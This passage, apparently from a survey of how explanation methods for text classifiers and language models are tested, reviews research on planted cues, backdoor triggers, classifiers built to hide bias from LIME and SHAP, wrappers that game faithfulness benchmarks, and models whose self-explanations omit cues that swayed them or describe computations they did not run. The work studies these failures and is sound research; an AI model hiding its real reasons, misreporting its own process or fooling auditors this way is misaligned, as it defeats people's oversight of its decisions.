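| Integrated gradients | −0.006 | 0.040 |

Occlusion suits this test because the trigger has no substitute, so removing it changes the response. If either of two triggers had been enough, as in "superb brilliant film", occlusion would have missed both. The low scores for the first version may be partly due to the model, since a model that does not always rely on the trigger has no single right explanation.

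Lee and colleagues also built small networks by hand, without training, so that every feature's role was known. One network had inputs that could not affect the class probabilities. The implementation of DeepLIFT in Captum, a widely used software library, nevertheless gave these inputs large scores, with an average error of 62.9. The error fell to zero when the researchers corrected the implementation. A test with a known answer can therefore reveal that a program implements an explanation method incorrectly.

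Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025), in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, used a more natural cue that had only a partial effect. They shortened film reviews to two sentences, inserted one actor's name into a few positive reviews and another's into a few negative ones, and trained GPT-2, prompted to act as a classifier, on these reviews. Although only about 0.3% of the training texts contained a planted name, the model learned to use both names. Accuracy on positive reviews fell from 84% to 54% when the "negative" actor replaced the original one, and accuracy on negative reviews fell from 70% to 33% with the "positive" actor.

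Eshuijs and colleagues tested whether attribution scores could distinguish the "negative" name from random names in 1,000 positive reviews. LIME did this better than integrated gradients. Their new method, which traces the label information from individual attention heads back to the tokens, did about as well as LIME on one measure and better on another. It needed one run of the model, while LIME needed 3,000. When they switched off the heads the method had identified, the average loss of accuracy from misleading names fell from about 30 points to 6, which is good evidence that those heads carried much of the cue's effect. But they had designed the method after studying how this model processed these names, so it may do less well on other cues.

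Other researchers plant cues to test the explanations a language model writes for its own labels. In *When Explanations Betray Backdoors*, Liu and Zou (2026) planted triggers in two models with about 7 billion parameters, using five classification datasets and four kinds of trigger. The triggers produced the attacker's chosen label at least 98.7% of the time. The models also wrote a short reason for each label, and Liu and Zou measured how closely its wording matched the text being classified.

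A trigger usually made the reasons match the text less well. In 39 of the 40 combinations of model, dataset and trigger, a text with a trigger looked more suspicious than a clean one at least 94% of the time. The measure shows only that something is wrong and does not identify the trigger. When Liu and Zou also trained one of the models to write reasons that matched the text, the figure fell to between 37% and 57%, compared with 50% for guessing. A check that needs more computation raised it to between 63% and 67%. They conclude that explanations can provide evidence but not a guarantee.

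Researchers can also put a cue in the prompt, without any training. In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) asked six language models to choose the better of two answers and give a reason. They labelled one answer as written in 1950 and the other as written in 2025, then swapped the labels. With creative writing, the swap changed how often Claude 3 Haiku chose the first answer by 71 percentage points. With factual answers, it changed how often GPT-4o did so by 30 points. In these tests, neither model mentioned the dates in its reasons.

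Qwen3-235B mentioned the dates in 57% of its reasons for factual answers but in only 5% for creative writing, although the swap changed its choices by about 30 points both times. A reason need not mention the dates if they made no difference to that choice, so even a faithful model would not mention them in 100% of its reasons. But when the swap shifted choices by 71 points and no reason mentioned the dates, many of the reasons must have omitted something that affected the choice. All six models are from 2024 or 2025, so the rates may differ for current models.

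### Randomising the model

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested explanations by replacing the weights of trained image classifiers with random numbers, starting at the output and working back layer by layer. An explanation that stays the same cannot depend on what the model learned. In a second test, they trained models on randomly shuffled labels until accuracy on the training images exceeded 95%, then compared the explanations with those from models trained on the correct labels.

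Plain gradients changed in both tests, so they passed. Guided backpropagation, a variant that discards negative values during the backward pass, gave almost the same picture even when every weight was random. Its pictures resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that outlines objects without using a trained model.

After Adebayo and colleagues had randomised many layers, integrated gradients and input-times-gradient still showed the outline of a bird, but the correlation between the old and new rankings fell to about zero when they took the signs of the scores into account. The outline remains visible because both methods multiply gradients by the image. Software that displays only the size of each score could therefore make an explanation of a random model look convincing. With text, a token might similarly keep a large score because its embedding is large, whatever the model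 has learned.

*Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) repeated the check and found that, on images, every method that leaves the gradients unmodified produced different maps when the weights were randomized. The result also depends on the images. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images that contained several objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided backpropagation then highlighted the right object and passed the check. When an image contains only one object, a method might highlight it for both a trained model and a random one, so similar maps do not prove that the method's output is independent of the model.

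Passing the check is weak evidence too. A program that assigned new random scores every time would also pass, because its explanations would change when the model did.

### A biased model that looks harmless

In the experiments so far, the models were not designed to mislead anyone who explained them. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, showed how someone could build a classifier that discriminates while its explanations look harmless. Their method exploits the fact that LIME and SHAP run the classifier on altered inputs that do not resemble real ones. The classifier has three parts, a biased model f, a harmless model ψ, and a detector that recognises altered inputs:

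$$e(x) = \begin{cases} f(x) & \text{if } x \text{ looks real} \\ \psi(x) & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Real people receive the biased decision, while LIME and SHAP mostly measure the harmless model.

Slack and colleagues tested this on three tabular datasets, not on text. On COMPAS records of criminal defendants, f predicted high risk for every African-American defendant and low risk for everyone else, while ψ used an invented feature unrelated to race. LIME ranked the invented feature first for every test record. In one example, the coefficient for race changed from −0.42 to 0. On the other two datasets, LIME ranked the harmless feature first for 100% and 91% of the records.

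SHAP was harder to fool than LIME. With one harmless feature, the attack displaced the sensitive feature from first place in 84% to 100% of records, depending on the dataset. With two harmless features, it succeeded in 67% of COMPAS records and 71% of records in a crime dataset. Because the detector sometimes misclassified real records as altered, the classifiers built to fool SHAP agreed with the biased model on only 75% to 91% of real records, compared with 100% for those built to fool LIME.

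The attack needs a reasonably accurate detector. LIME became very vulnerable once the detector's F1 exceeded 0.8. SHAP was affected at an F1 of around 0.45, but hiding the bias completely required a very accurate detector. Changing LIME's settings did not weaken the attack.

LIME's altered texts should be even easier to recognise than altered tables, since on average they are missing about half their words. A detector could look for broken grammar or mask symbols. Erasure tests would offer little protection, because they also run the classifier on damaged texts and would partly measure the harmless model. *SHLIME* (2025) proposes a defence for LIME and SHAP. An auditor who suspects a feature can test it more directly, for example by changing only the race in an otherwise intact record. The changed record should still look real, so the biased model would probably handle it and the decision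 would change.

Slack and colleagues conclude that existing post-hoc explanations are not enough to determine whether a classifier discriminates. Their conclusion applies most clearly when the developer has a reason to hide something. An honest developer's model has no component designed to detect damaged texts, though its responses to them may still be misleading.

### Evidence spread over many words

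Planted cues are usually one or two tokens that decide the label almost perfectly, while a real classifier might combine weak evidence from 30 words with negation and sarcasm. Bastings and colleagues chose simple cues partly because a heat-map can display them. They doubt that a reader could work out from a dozen highlighted words that the model relied on a grammatical pattern, even if every highlight were correct. In their tests, explanation methods did worse in many cases when the cue had two tokens instead of one, and mostly did worse on longer texts, so good results with planted tokens may overstate how well the methods work on ordinary reviews.

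The right explanation is less clear when a model uses several kinds of evidence. Zhou and colleagues varied r, the probability of keeping the original label, so that the original image and the planted cue could both be useful. They calculate that, for a nearly perfect classifier, the cue's share of the accuracy-based Shapley value must be at least 1.5 − r. As r rises, the data become more realistic but the test becomes less precise. The cue must receive all the credit at r = 0.5, but any share from 0.7 to 1 is acceptable at r = 0.8, because the model may rely on the original image to varying degrees.

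A token's position can also be misleading when the model combines information from the whole text. Eshuijs and colleagues warn that a language model may collect its assessment of a sentence at the final full stop. Their method would then give the full stop a high score, although the evidence came from the words before it.

If a method fails to find a planted cue, that is a good reason not to use it on a similar model, since the test is easy. Finding the cue supports using the method to look for cues of that kind, but is only weak evidence of how well it explains more complicated decisions.

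One alternative is to test features that the model learned on its own. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) altered 116 internal features of a language model and compared the effects with SHAP's scores for those features. In the simpler of two settings, the correlation was 0.26 for the size of the effects and about zero for their direction. Agreement on size was higher when the researchers altered the features only at the last token instead of at every token. Without a planted answer, the measured faithfulness again depends on how the tester intervenes.

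## Whether the measures agree, and whether they can be gamed

Two common measures of faithfulness disagree about explanations for the film-review sentence "A cop story that understands the medium amazingly well". Sufficiency ranks an explanation from occlusion first of four and one from LIME last. The other measure is the share of tokens that a tester has to erase, in order of their scores, before the label changes, and it ranks LIME first and occlusion last. Chan, Kong and Liang (2022) give this example in *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods* and conclude that the measures themselves need testing.

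### Real explanations against random ones

To test a measure, researchers need pairs of explanations in which they know which is more faithful. Chan and colleagues assume that an explanation computed from the model is more faithful than random scores. For each pair, they took an explanation from LIME, occlusion or one of four gradient variants, and a list of random numbers between 0 and 1. They define the diagnosticity of a measure F as

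$$D(F) = P(u \succ_F v \mid u \succ v),$$

the probability that F gives the better score to u when u is more faithful than v. They used 8,000 pairs for each combination of three datasets and two classifiers, BERT and a small convolutional network. The table gives the average diagnosticity in percent, and the number of times the classifier has to run per text.

| Measure | BERT | Small network | Runs |
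|---|---|---|---|
| Whether erasing the top token changes the label | 8.1 | 10.5 | 1 |
| Share of tokens erased before the label changes | 67.6 | 64.0 | 39 |
| Sufficiency | 73.6 | 75.1 | 5 |
| Comprehensiveness | 76.7 | 75.5 | 5 |
| Correlation of scores with the effects of single erasures | 66.9 | 71.0 | 87 |
| Monotonicity: correlation of scores with the probability as tokens return | 73.3 | 74.9 | 87 |

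Chan and colleagues recommend comprehensiveness and sufficiency, which combine high diagnosticity with few runs. The 8.1% in the top row is low because erasing one token rarely changes the label, so most pairs end in a tie, and a tie counts as a failure. It does not mean that this measure usually gives random scores the better result.

Even comprehensiveness fails to give the real explanation the better score about a quarter of the time. This matters less when results are combined over many texts. If the errors were independent, a majority vote over 25 texts would favour the real explanations more than 99% of the time. But Chan and colleagues also want to use such measures to catch individual unfaithful explanations in a running system, and an error rate of one in four is too high for that.

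The assumption behind the pairs is also uncertain, because some real explanations are probably worse than random ones, as integrated gradients appeared to be for a recurrent network under Recursive ROAR. Chan and colleagues prove that if at most a share ε of the pairs are the wrong way round, the estimate of diagnosticity is off by at most ε, but nobody knows ε. If it were 5%, the possible error would exceed the three-point gap between comprehensiveness and sufficiency on BERT. In addition, about a third of the real explanations come from LIME and occlusion, which erase words just as the measures do.

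A later test gave much lower figures. *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics* (2023) reports an average diagnosticity of 0.394 for normalised comprehensiveness and 0.349 for normalised sufficiency, both below the 0.5 expected from random guessing if there were no ties. Ties may explain part of the difference, because the normalised scores have a floor and a ceiling. "Soft" versions, which use the token scores instead of a cutoff, reached 0.529 and 0.462. The four measures also ranked the attribution methods differently. The soft versions may be biased too, since *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) warns that perturbation measures can penalise a method for how much information its scores remove.

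### Models edited to have a known reason

Although random scores are a natural baseline for an attribution, random words would not be a usable baseline for an explanation written in sentences. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, therefore compare two sensible explanations and edit the model so that only one is faithful to it. For the question "Is Paris the capital of France?", they edit one copy of a language model to treat Berlin as the capital and another to treat London as the capital, so both copies should answer no. The explanation that Berlin is the capital is then faithful only to the Berlin copy. In the main experiments, they make the edit by stating the false fact in the prompt.

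They tested seven measures on two models, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B. Four of the measures alter an explanation written before the answer, by cutting it short, replacing it with dots, inserting mistakes or paraphrasing it, and record how the answer's probability changes. A fifth, CC-SHAP, uses Shapley values to compare the input tokens that matter to the answer with those that matter to the explanation. The table gives the share of pairs in which the faithful explanation got the better score, for Qwen and then Gemma, where guessing would give 0.5.

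| Measure | Checking facts | Analogies | Counting objects | Combining several facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cutting short | 0.75 / 0.42 | 0.50 / 0.30 | 0.47 / 0.29 | 0.49 / 0.47 |
| Dots | 0.82 / 0.28 | 0.55 / 0.55 | 0.43 / 0.27 | 0.52 / 0.47 |
| Mistakes | 0.49 / 0.41 | 0.58 / 0.60 | 0.58 / 0.42 | 0.44 / 0.55 |
| Paraphrasing | 0.56 / 0.56 | 0.56 / 0.51 | 0.61 / 0.58 | 0.51 / 0.54 |
| CC-SHAP | 0.56 / 0.60 | 0.32 / 0.94 | 0.54 / 0.51 | 0.49 / 0.54 |

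Paraphrasing was the most reliable measure, but it beat guessing significantly in only five of the eight columns of results. No measure did so when the model had to combine several facts. Replacing the explanation with dots worked well for Qwen on fact-checking but badly for Gemma.

The design depends on the edits working. Zaman and Srivastava checked this by testing whether the edited model assigned a higher probability to the wording of the explanation that was supposed to be faithful. It nearly always did for fact-checking, but less than half the time for analogies, so CC-SHAP's extreme scores on analogies are weak evidence about CC-SHAP. Passing the check doesn't prove that an edit worked, because a model could assign a higher probability to a sentence about Berlin once it appears in the prompt, without using that fact to answer.

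The other two measures give only a few possible scores. One checks whether an explanation helps a second model predict the answer. The other inserts a word into the question and, if the answer changes, checks whether the explanation mentions the word. Their diagnosticity was between 0 and 0.08, probably because of ties again. When Zaman and Srivastava reduced the dots measure to a yes-or-no result, its diagnosticity for Qwen on fact-checking fell from 0.824 to 0.008. Yes-or-no measures can't separate these pairs, but they don't systematically give the wrong explanation a higher score.

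These figures come from the February 2025 version. In the version published that November, Zaman and Srivastava report that the dots measure did best overall, but that results still vary with the task and the model, so the studies so far do not justify choosing one of these measures for every model.

### Five criteria and one average

*A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification* (Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues, 2020) scored attribution methods on five criteria, using three datasets and three kinds of network, including BERT. The first three criteria were how much masking the highest-scoring tokens reduces performance, how closely the scores agree with human annotations, and how well they predict the model's confidence. The other two compared the explanations with the network's internal activity. Explanations should be similar when two models process a text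 similarly, or when one model processes two texts similarly.

Atanasova and colleagues rescaled the five results to lie between 0 and 1 and averaged them. A gradient method came first or second in all nine combinations of network and dataset, and LIME came first in two. For BERT on e-SNLI, LIME scored 0.809, input-times-gradient 0.796, occlusion 0.523 and the random baseline 0.201. On film reviews, the plain gradient scored 0.687 and LIME 0.604, while occlusion scored 0.323, below the random baseline at 0.517.

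The gradient figures use the length of each token's vector. Averaging the vector's entries instead lowered the input-times-gradient score from 0.796 to 0.364 on e-SNLI, a drop larger than the gap between most methods. Bastings and colleagues found a similar effect with planted tokens.

The criteria rank the methods differently, which the average hides. LIME, occlusion and Shapley values were best at predicting the model's confidence, as Atanasova and colleagues expected, because these methods compute their scores from changes in confidence. Gradients did best in the masking test, the criterion closest to faithfulness in the usual sense. That contradicts the first ERASER results, in which LIME beat gradients on every dataset. The masking test measured performance against the correct labels and masked up to 100% of the tokens, whereas ERASER measures the probability of the predicted label and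 erases at most half. Either difference could have changed the ranking. The average also includes agreement with annotators, which measures plausibility, so it does not rank the methods by faithfulness alone.

### Why the rankings reverse

Such reversals are also common outside text classification. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* cites Tomsett and colleagues, who found that popular faithfulness measures correlate weakly and that the method that ranks highest on one often ranks lowest on another. The paper recommends reporting several measures along with their disagreements. This is more honest than reporting only the most favourable measure, but readers still won't know which to believe.

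Shanklin and colleagues trace such reversals to the different claims that the measures test. In their analysis, a measure has to specify which altered inputs to compare with the original, what response from the model counts in the explanation's favour, and how to combine the results. Infidelity, for example, treats the scores as predictions. If a tester deletes a set of words D, the sum of their scores φ should equal the fall in probability:

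$$\text{infidelity} = \mathbb{E}_D\left[\Big(\sum_{i \in D}\varphi_i - \big(F(x) - F(x \setminus D)\big)\Big)^2\right].$$

A lower score is better. The small classifier shows how much the result depends on the choice of D. One explanation of "superb brilliant film" gives the words 0.4, 0.4 and 0, and another gives them 0, 0 and 0.1.

| Test | Scores 0.4, 0.4, 0 | Scores 0, 0, 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Infidelity, deleting one word at a time (lower is better) | 0.107 | 0.003 |
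| Infidelity, deleting all three words (lower is better) | 0 | 0.49 |
| Comprehensiveness of the top two words (higher is better) | 0.8 | 0 |

Deleting any single word leaves the probability unchanged, so the explanation with scores near zero predicts the effects better, even though it ranks "film" highest. Deleting all the words lowers the probability by 0.8, as the other explanation predicts. None of these results is an error, and a high diagnosticity would not settle which test to use, because it shows only how well a measure separates real explanations from random ones.

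Small differences in a formula can also matter. In the tests by Chan and colleagues, monotonicity gave the real explanation the better score for 76% of pairs on SST with BERT. Zhou and Shah used a version that correlates the probability with the tokens' ranks instead of their scores. On SST with RoBERTa, random explanations averaged 0.599 and beat all five attribution methods, which scored between 0.342 and 0.521. Zhou and Shah conclude that the rank version has a fundamental flaw. The two studies used different models, so the formula may not be the only reason their results differ.

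### Raising the scores with a wrapper

All these tests assume that nobody has designed the classifier to score well on them. Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people optimise it. In *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues raised a classifier's ERASER scores while leaving its predictions and explanations on ordinary texts essentially unchanged.

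Their method relies on the fact that a text with its important words missing looks different from an ordinary text, as does a handful of important words without the rest. They trained a detector to distinguish ordinary texts, rationales alone and texts without their rationales. For the latter two, the detector also identifies the label that the classifier originally predicted. They then wrapped the classifier in a program that behaves as follows:

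- For an ordinary text, it returns the classifier's own probabilities.
- For a rationale alone, it gives the original label a probability of 1.
- For a text without its rationale, it gives the original label a probability of 0.

Suppose a classifier gives a review a 0.7 probability of being positive, and 0.4 after a tester erases the rationale. Its comprehensiveness is the difference, 0.3. With the wrapper, the probability after erasure is 0, so comprehensiveness rises to 0.7. The probability from the rationale alone is 1, so sufficiency becomes 0.7 − 1, or −0.3. Both are the best possible scores for a classifier that gives the full text a probability of 0.7.

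The table shows the results for BERT on ERASER's film reviews, with the top 10% of tokens as the rationale. The classifier's F1 was 92.4 with and without the wrapper.

| Explanation | Comprehensiveness: original | Comprehensiveness: wrapped | Sufficiency: original | Sufficiency: wrapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.18 | 0.89 | 0.11 | 0.09 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.26 | 0.83 | 0.08 | 0.09 |
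| LIME | 0.38 | 0.82 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| Random | 0.01 | 0.65 | 0.06 | −0.12 |

Comprehensiveness rose by 0.59 on average, and by 0.63 on BoolQ. Sufficiency improved by only 0.05 on film reviews, where it was already close to its limit, and by 0.20 on BoolQ. With the wrapper, random explanations scored higher on comprehensiveness than LIME did without it, even though random scores contain no information about the model.

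Some of the paper's figures may be copying errors, because it prints identical results for random explanations on film reviews and BoolQ, and several rows for FEVER match those for Evidence Inference. The detector's mistakes also lowered F1 by up to 1.5 points on FEVER. LIME runs the classifier on altered texts, so its explanations might change if someone reran it on the wrapped classifier. None of this affects the main result, because the gains in comprehensiveness were large for every method and dataset.

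Hsia and colleagues also gamed EVAL-X, an evaluator meant to detect extracts that encode the label. Someone who has its weights can search a review for a single token that makes it output the desired label. To game it without the weights, they trained four imitations of the evaluator and chose tokens by a vote among them. With 100 tokens per review, EVAL-X recovered the correct label 91.0% of the time, close to the classifier's own accuracy of 92.5%.

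They conclude that neither set of measures is suitable as a benchmark, because optimising a good benchmark should produce real improvements. They note that lowering the error rate on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, required genuine advances in computer vision.

### Replies to the attack

Slack and colleagues had already used a similar attack to hide a biased model from LIME. Ju and colleagues had replied that a neural network is a black box because its calculations are too complicated to understand, even though anyone with the model can inspect them. An investigator who knows the model's structure would see the detector and could apply the explanation method to the part that handles real texts.

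This is a good reply for developers who explain their own models, but it doesn't help an outside auditor who can only submit texts and read the probabilities. Inspection could also fail if a developer trained a single network to imitate the wrapped classifier, because there would be no separate detector to find.

The problem can also arise without bad intent. Training a classifier to score well on both measures, as UNIREX does, might teach it to respond to damaged texts as the wrapper does.

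### Turning a measure into an explanation method

Another way to optimise a measure is to leave the classifier alone and search for the explanation that scores best. Hase and colleagues treated explanation as a search for the tokens with the best sufficiency or comprehensiveness. Zhou and Shah generalise this idea, calling a measure solvable if one can define an explanation as whatever optimises it. Some measures have a known solution. Occlusion is the best possible method for a measure of whether erasing the top token changes the label, because its top token is the one whose erasure lowers the probability most. It also gets a perfect 1.0 on a measure of the correlation between token scores and the effects of erasing each token alone, since its scores are those effects.

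Zhou and Shah used a beam search for comprehensiveness and sufficiency, and NAOPC later adapted that search to find its own limits. Even when the search kept only one partial ranking at each step, it scored 0.717 on comprehensiveness in 0.38 seconds, while LIME scored 0.682 in 4.75 seconds.

An optimised explanation might score higher on the formula without describing the model any better, so Zhou and Shah tested the rankings in other ways. They measured the share of words erased before the label changes, where lower is better. The search had the best result, 25.2%, compared with 28.1% for LIME. They also added random noise to the rankings, because a ranking that depends on unusual reactions to particular word combinations should get worse quickly. The search's comprehensiveness fell slightly faster than that of other methods but remained the highest. Both tests erase words, so they would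 miss any fault that all erasure measures share.

Their tests with planted cues are more independent, and the search did less well on them. When a planted word determined the label, the search, LIME and occlusion all found it every time. With a planted sentence in both classes, LIME and occlusion ranked 72% of its words at the top, the plain gradient 70% and the search 67%. The gradient had the worst comprehensiveness of the five methods, at 0.327, and the search had the best, yet the gradient did slightly better on this test.

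Zhou and Shah explain why a test with planted cues is harder to optimise than an erasure score. An erasure score depends only on the classifier, the text and the explanation, all of which are available to the method that produces the explanation. A planted-cue test also depends on which words the tester planted. The method does not have access to that information, just as a classifier does not have access to the correct labels when researchers measure its accuracy.

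### The circularity objection

A measure can become an explanation method, which supports the objection of Ju and colleagues that an erasure test only compares one explanation method with another. In their comparison, occlusion, Marg and HEDGE each won the test most like its own procedure. To rule out the scoring formula as the cause, they combined two ways of changing the text with two ways of summarising the resulting curve. The winner depended on how the test changed the text, not on the formula. Occlusion won with both summaries when the test deleted words, and Marg won with both when it replaced them with words suggested by BERT.

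Ju and colleagues conclude that researchers should stop using erasure tests to compare attribution methods. Zhou and Shah draw almost the opposite conclusion from the same observation and recommend using the explanations that optimise the test. They add that an explanation method can also be turned into a measure, since one could score every explanation by its distance from LIME's. LIME would then be perfect by definition, which shows that a measure needs some justification other than the scores it produces.

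Defenders of erasure can answer that the fall in probability after a deletion is a fact about the classifier, whichever explanation method predicted it. If the explanation is that the label depends on "superb", deleting the word tests that directly. On this view, which fits Shanklin and colleagues' account, the resemblance between the explanation method and the test is a problem only when someone presents the result as a measure of faithfulness in general.

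Deleting words, as the test does, does not guarantee a method a higher score, either. In Zhou and Shah's experiments, occlusion had a comprehensiveness of 0.509, while integrated gradients, which deletes no words, had 0.525. Occlusion deletes one word at a time, so it cannot detect the effects of deleting many words together, as the test does.

### Comparisons that survive

Despite the gaming results, the measures can still compare attribution methods on one fixed classifier, provided that nobody trained or wrapped it to raise the scores. The tester should average over many texts, include random scores as a baseline, and describe the result in terms of the change made to the text. By these standards, LIME's lead over plain gradients on short film reviews is credible as a claim about the effect of deleting words. In Zhou and Shah's experiments, LIME's comprehensiveness was more than twice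 that of plain gradients, which in turn beat random scores.

The lead does not hold in every test and task. Gradients did better in the masking test by Atanasova and colleagues, and the two methods were almost level on Zaman and Belinkov's sentence pairs. A lead is more convincing if it persists when the tester changes the text in a different way. In the comparison by Ju and colleagues, occlusion beat HEDGE in both tests that changed the important words and lost only when the test padded the unimportant ones. These results are a reason to prefer occlusion for finding which words a label depends on, and some reason to prefer HEDGE for finding a short extract that preserves the label.

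## When the classifier is a language model that explains itself

Developers can now classify texts without training a classifier. For example, they can ask a general-purpose large language model whether a review is positive or negative and read the label from the reply. They can also ask the model which words decided the label. Researchers call the answer a self-explanation, and generating it takes little extra computation.

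A self-explanation can look exactly like an attribution. A model asked to score the words of "superb brilliant film" might return 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1. But it generates those numbers in the same way as any other text, whereas software computes an occlusion score by removing a word and running the model again. The model's design doesn't guarantee a faithful explanation either, because the model reads the whole review and can use words that it leaves out of its explanation.

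In *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?* (2026), Teofili, Firmani and colleagues asked three models how they had computed such scores, and collected 20 replies from each. ChatGPT-5 usually described running LIME, complete with formulas. LIME needs many runs on altered inputs, which a model cannot do while writing one reply, and several replies described the numbers as "illustrative placeholders". Claude Sonnet 4.6 consistently described a rule of thumb and stated that it had not run LIME. The small model Llama 3.1 8B named a different method from one case to the next. These descriptions are self-explanations too, so even Claude's consistent account is weak evidence of how it produced its scores.

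*From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) argues that a language model is unlikely to be really introspecting when it explains its label, because it writes the explanation without information about the process that produced the label. The paper adds that asking for an explanation can change the label. A self-explanation could still be accurate, so researchers have to test it.

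### Testing with labels alone

Computing comprehensiveness and sufficiency requires the probability the model assigns to the label. When a model's weights are public, software can read this probability directly. *TabSHAP* (2026) adds up the probabilities of the tokens that express each label, such as "Yes" with and without a leading space, and rescales the totals to sum to one.

Companies that sell access to closed models may return only text, without label probabilities, so a tester sees only whether the label changed. The tester could estimate the probability to within about 10 percentage points by asking the same question 100 times, but occlusion on a 200-token review would then need 20,100 paid calls instead of 201.

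*RoPE-LIME* (2026) queries the closed model only once, then uses a small open model to compute how changes to the prompt affect the probability of the closed model's reply. The resulting scores describe the small model, not the closed one.

A further problem with replies longer than a label is that a model may express the same idea in other words after a tester removes part of the prompt, as *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) points out. The probability of the original wording then falls, although the content of the answer is the same.

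Herrewijnen and colleagues consider erasure tests unsuitable for language models. The same prompt can produce different labels on different runs, removing a comma can change the label, and the model may refuse to label damaged text. Testers can allow for much of this by repeating calls and deleting random words for comparison. They can't as easily allow for a model that answers from general knowledge or from the remaining text. Patil (2025), in *Support-Contra Asymmetry in LLM Explanations*, removed the words that a simple linear classifier found most indicative of a news item's topic. The language model was still right 84.8% of the time, compared with 85.4% after random removals.

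In another test that needs only labels, researchers ask the model to edit a text just enough to reverse the label it gave, then have it classify the edited text as a new case. Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) ran this test on ten open models in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, using ERASER's film reviews and e-SNLI. With the basic prompt, the smallest Llama model's edits to film reviews reversed the label 3% of the time, while the largest Qwen model's edits did so 94% of the time.

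The paper concludes that larger models explain themselves more faithfully, but they also write better. In its example, a film that was "dull, predictable, and failed to engage the audience" becomes "engaging, enjoyable, and pleasantly surprising". Any competent classifier would label the new version positive, so the change of label does not show which of the three complaints produced the original negative label.

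Kalyvas and colleagues also asked the model to list the decisive words before editing them. For the three largest Qwen models, the edits then overlapped more with human rationales on both datasets but reversed the label less often, so the explanations became more plausible but, by this test, less faithful. This pattern was not general, since listing the words first raised the reversal rate in 11 of the 20 combinations of model and dataset.

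### Self-explanations compared with post-hoc methods

Teofili and colleagues compared self-explanations with post-hoc explanations on entity resolution, the task of deciding whether two records, such as two shops' listings for a camera, describe the same thing. They used ten datasets, three models and three styles of prompt for the self-explanations. The post-hoc methods included LEMON, which is based on LIME, and CERTA, which copies values from other records into one record in the pair until the label changes.

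To test the scores, the researchers removed between 10% and 90% of the fields or words, most important first, and measured the area under the curve of the model's F1. A smaller area is better because it means F1 dropped sooner. The area was between 0.13 and 0.32 for self-explanations and below 0.1 for the post-hoc methods. The average gap between the two ranged from 0.048, for ChatGPT-5 with one style of prompt, to 0.247 for Llama.

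They also tested edits meant to reverse the label. When the edits changed whole fields, those from self-explanations reversed the label 63% to 81% of the time, and those from the other methods did so 82% to 100% of the time. CERTA always scored 100%, as expected of a method that keeps editing until the label changes. A user could check a model's own proposed edit with one more call to the model, and discard the edit if the label doesn't change.

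As with LIME's lead in ERASER, LEMON and CERTA's advantage in the removal test is partly built in, because they also work by altering inputs. F1 also depends on the correct labels, and the study includes no random scores for comparison. But the self-explanations ranked the fields differently when the prompt changed, a problem that does not depend on the test. The correlation between rankings from different prompts was often between 0 and 0.5 for Claude and Llama, and averaged about 0.6 for ChatGPT-5. Two conflicting rankings cannot both be right unless the change of prompt also changed how the model decided.

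The post-hoc methods used by far the most tokens, because every altered record requires another call to the model. Teofili and colleagues therefore built a hybrid called Ellmer, which collects self-explanations from three prompts, keeps the features they most often rank highly, and runs a post-hoc method on those features only. The version based on CERTA scored within about 0.01 of CERTA itself in the removal test. The paper gives the saving in tokens as up to a factor of 10 in its abstract, but as a factor of 10 to 100 in its results.

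If none of the self-explanations mentions a decisive feature, the hybrid's post-hoc method may never examine it. This is a realistic risk when the aim is to find an embarrassing or unexpected cue, because the language models that Marioriyad and colleagues tested often failed to mention the date labels that had swayed their choices.

### Training models to explain themselves better

Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025), in *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, used occlusion to create training examples. They scored each text's words by replacing them with "[REDACTED]", then trained the language model Tulu 2 to name the highest-scoring word when asked for the most important one. They counted an explanation as faithful if redacting the named word changed the model's label.

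The table gives the percentage of explanations that passed, along with the larger model's accuracy on the task itself.

| Task | 7B model: before → after | 13B model: before → after | 13B accuracy: before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of tweets | 12.0 → 30.0 | 14.0 → 25.5 | 71.2 → 78.8 |
| SNLI sentence pairs | 19.9 → 45.7 | 17.7 → 29.9 | 81.4 → 65.3 |
| Topic of news items | 24.8 → 19.9 | 18.5 → 28.1 | 81.5 → 59.7 |

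The trained model's pass rate of 30% is close to the highest possible, because most labels do not depend on any single word. Redacting the word that occlusion ranked first in each tweet changed the smaller model's label only 34.2% of the time, and with two labels, no other choice of one word could do much better.

The gains on the other two tasks are harder to interpret. Doi and colleagues report no significant loss of accuracy, but their figures show that the larger model's accuracy fell by 16 and 22 points. A model that has become worse at a task may also change its label more readily when any word is removed. Redacting random words before and after training would have shown how much of the gain came from better explanations. Training on correct labels alone did not produce similar gains, so further training on the task does not fully explain them.

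Some of the improvement transferred to new tasks and datasets. On tweets, models trained to name one word also did better when they could name several, and the larger model's pass rate rose from 23.4% to 43.5%. Training on tweets also raised the larger model's pass rate by 7.2 points on SNLI and 4.4 points on news, and made it better at rewriting tweets to change their label, which it had not practised. Models trained only on redacting or rewriting texts did not reliably improve on new tasks.

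Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026), in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, trained models to leave irrelevant factors out of their explanations as well as to mention relevant ones. They inserted a word such as "secretly" into a question and checked whether the answer changed. They rewarded the model for mentioning the word if it had changed the answer and for omitting it otherwise. After training, the correlation between a word's influence on the answer and its mention in the explanation was 0.54 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.40 for Qwen3 8B.

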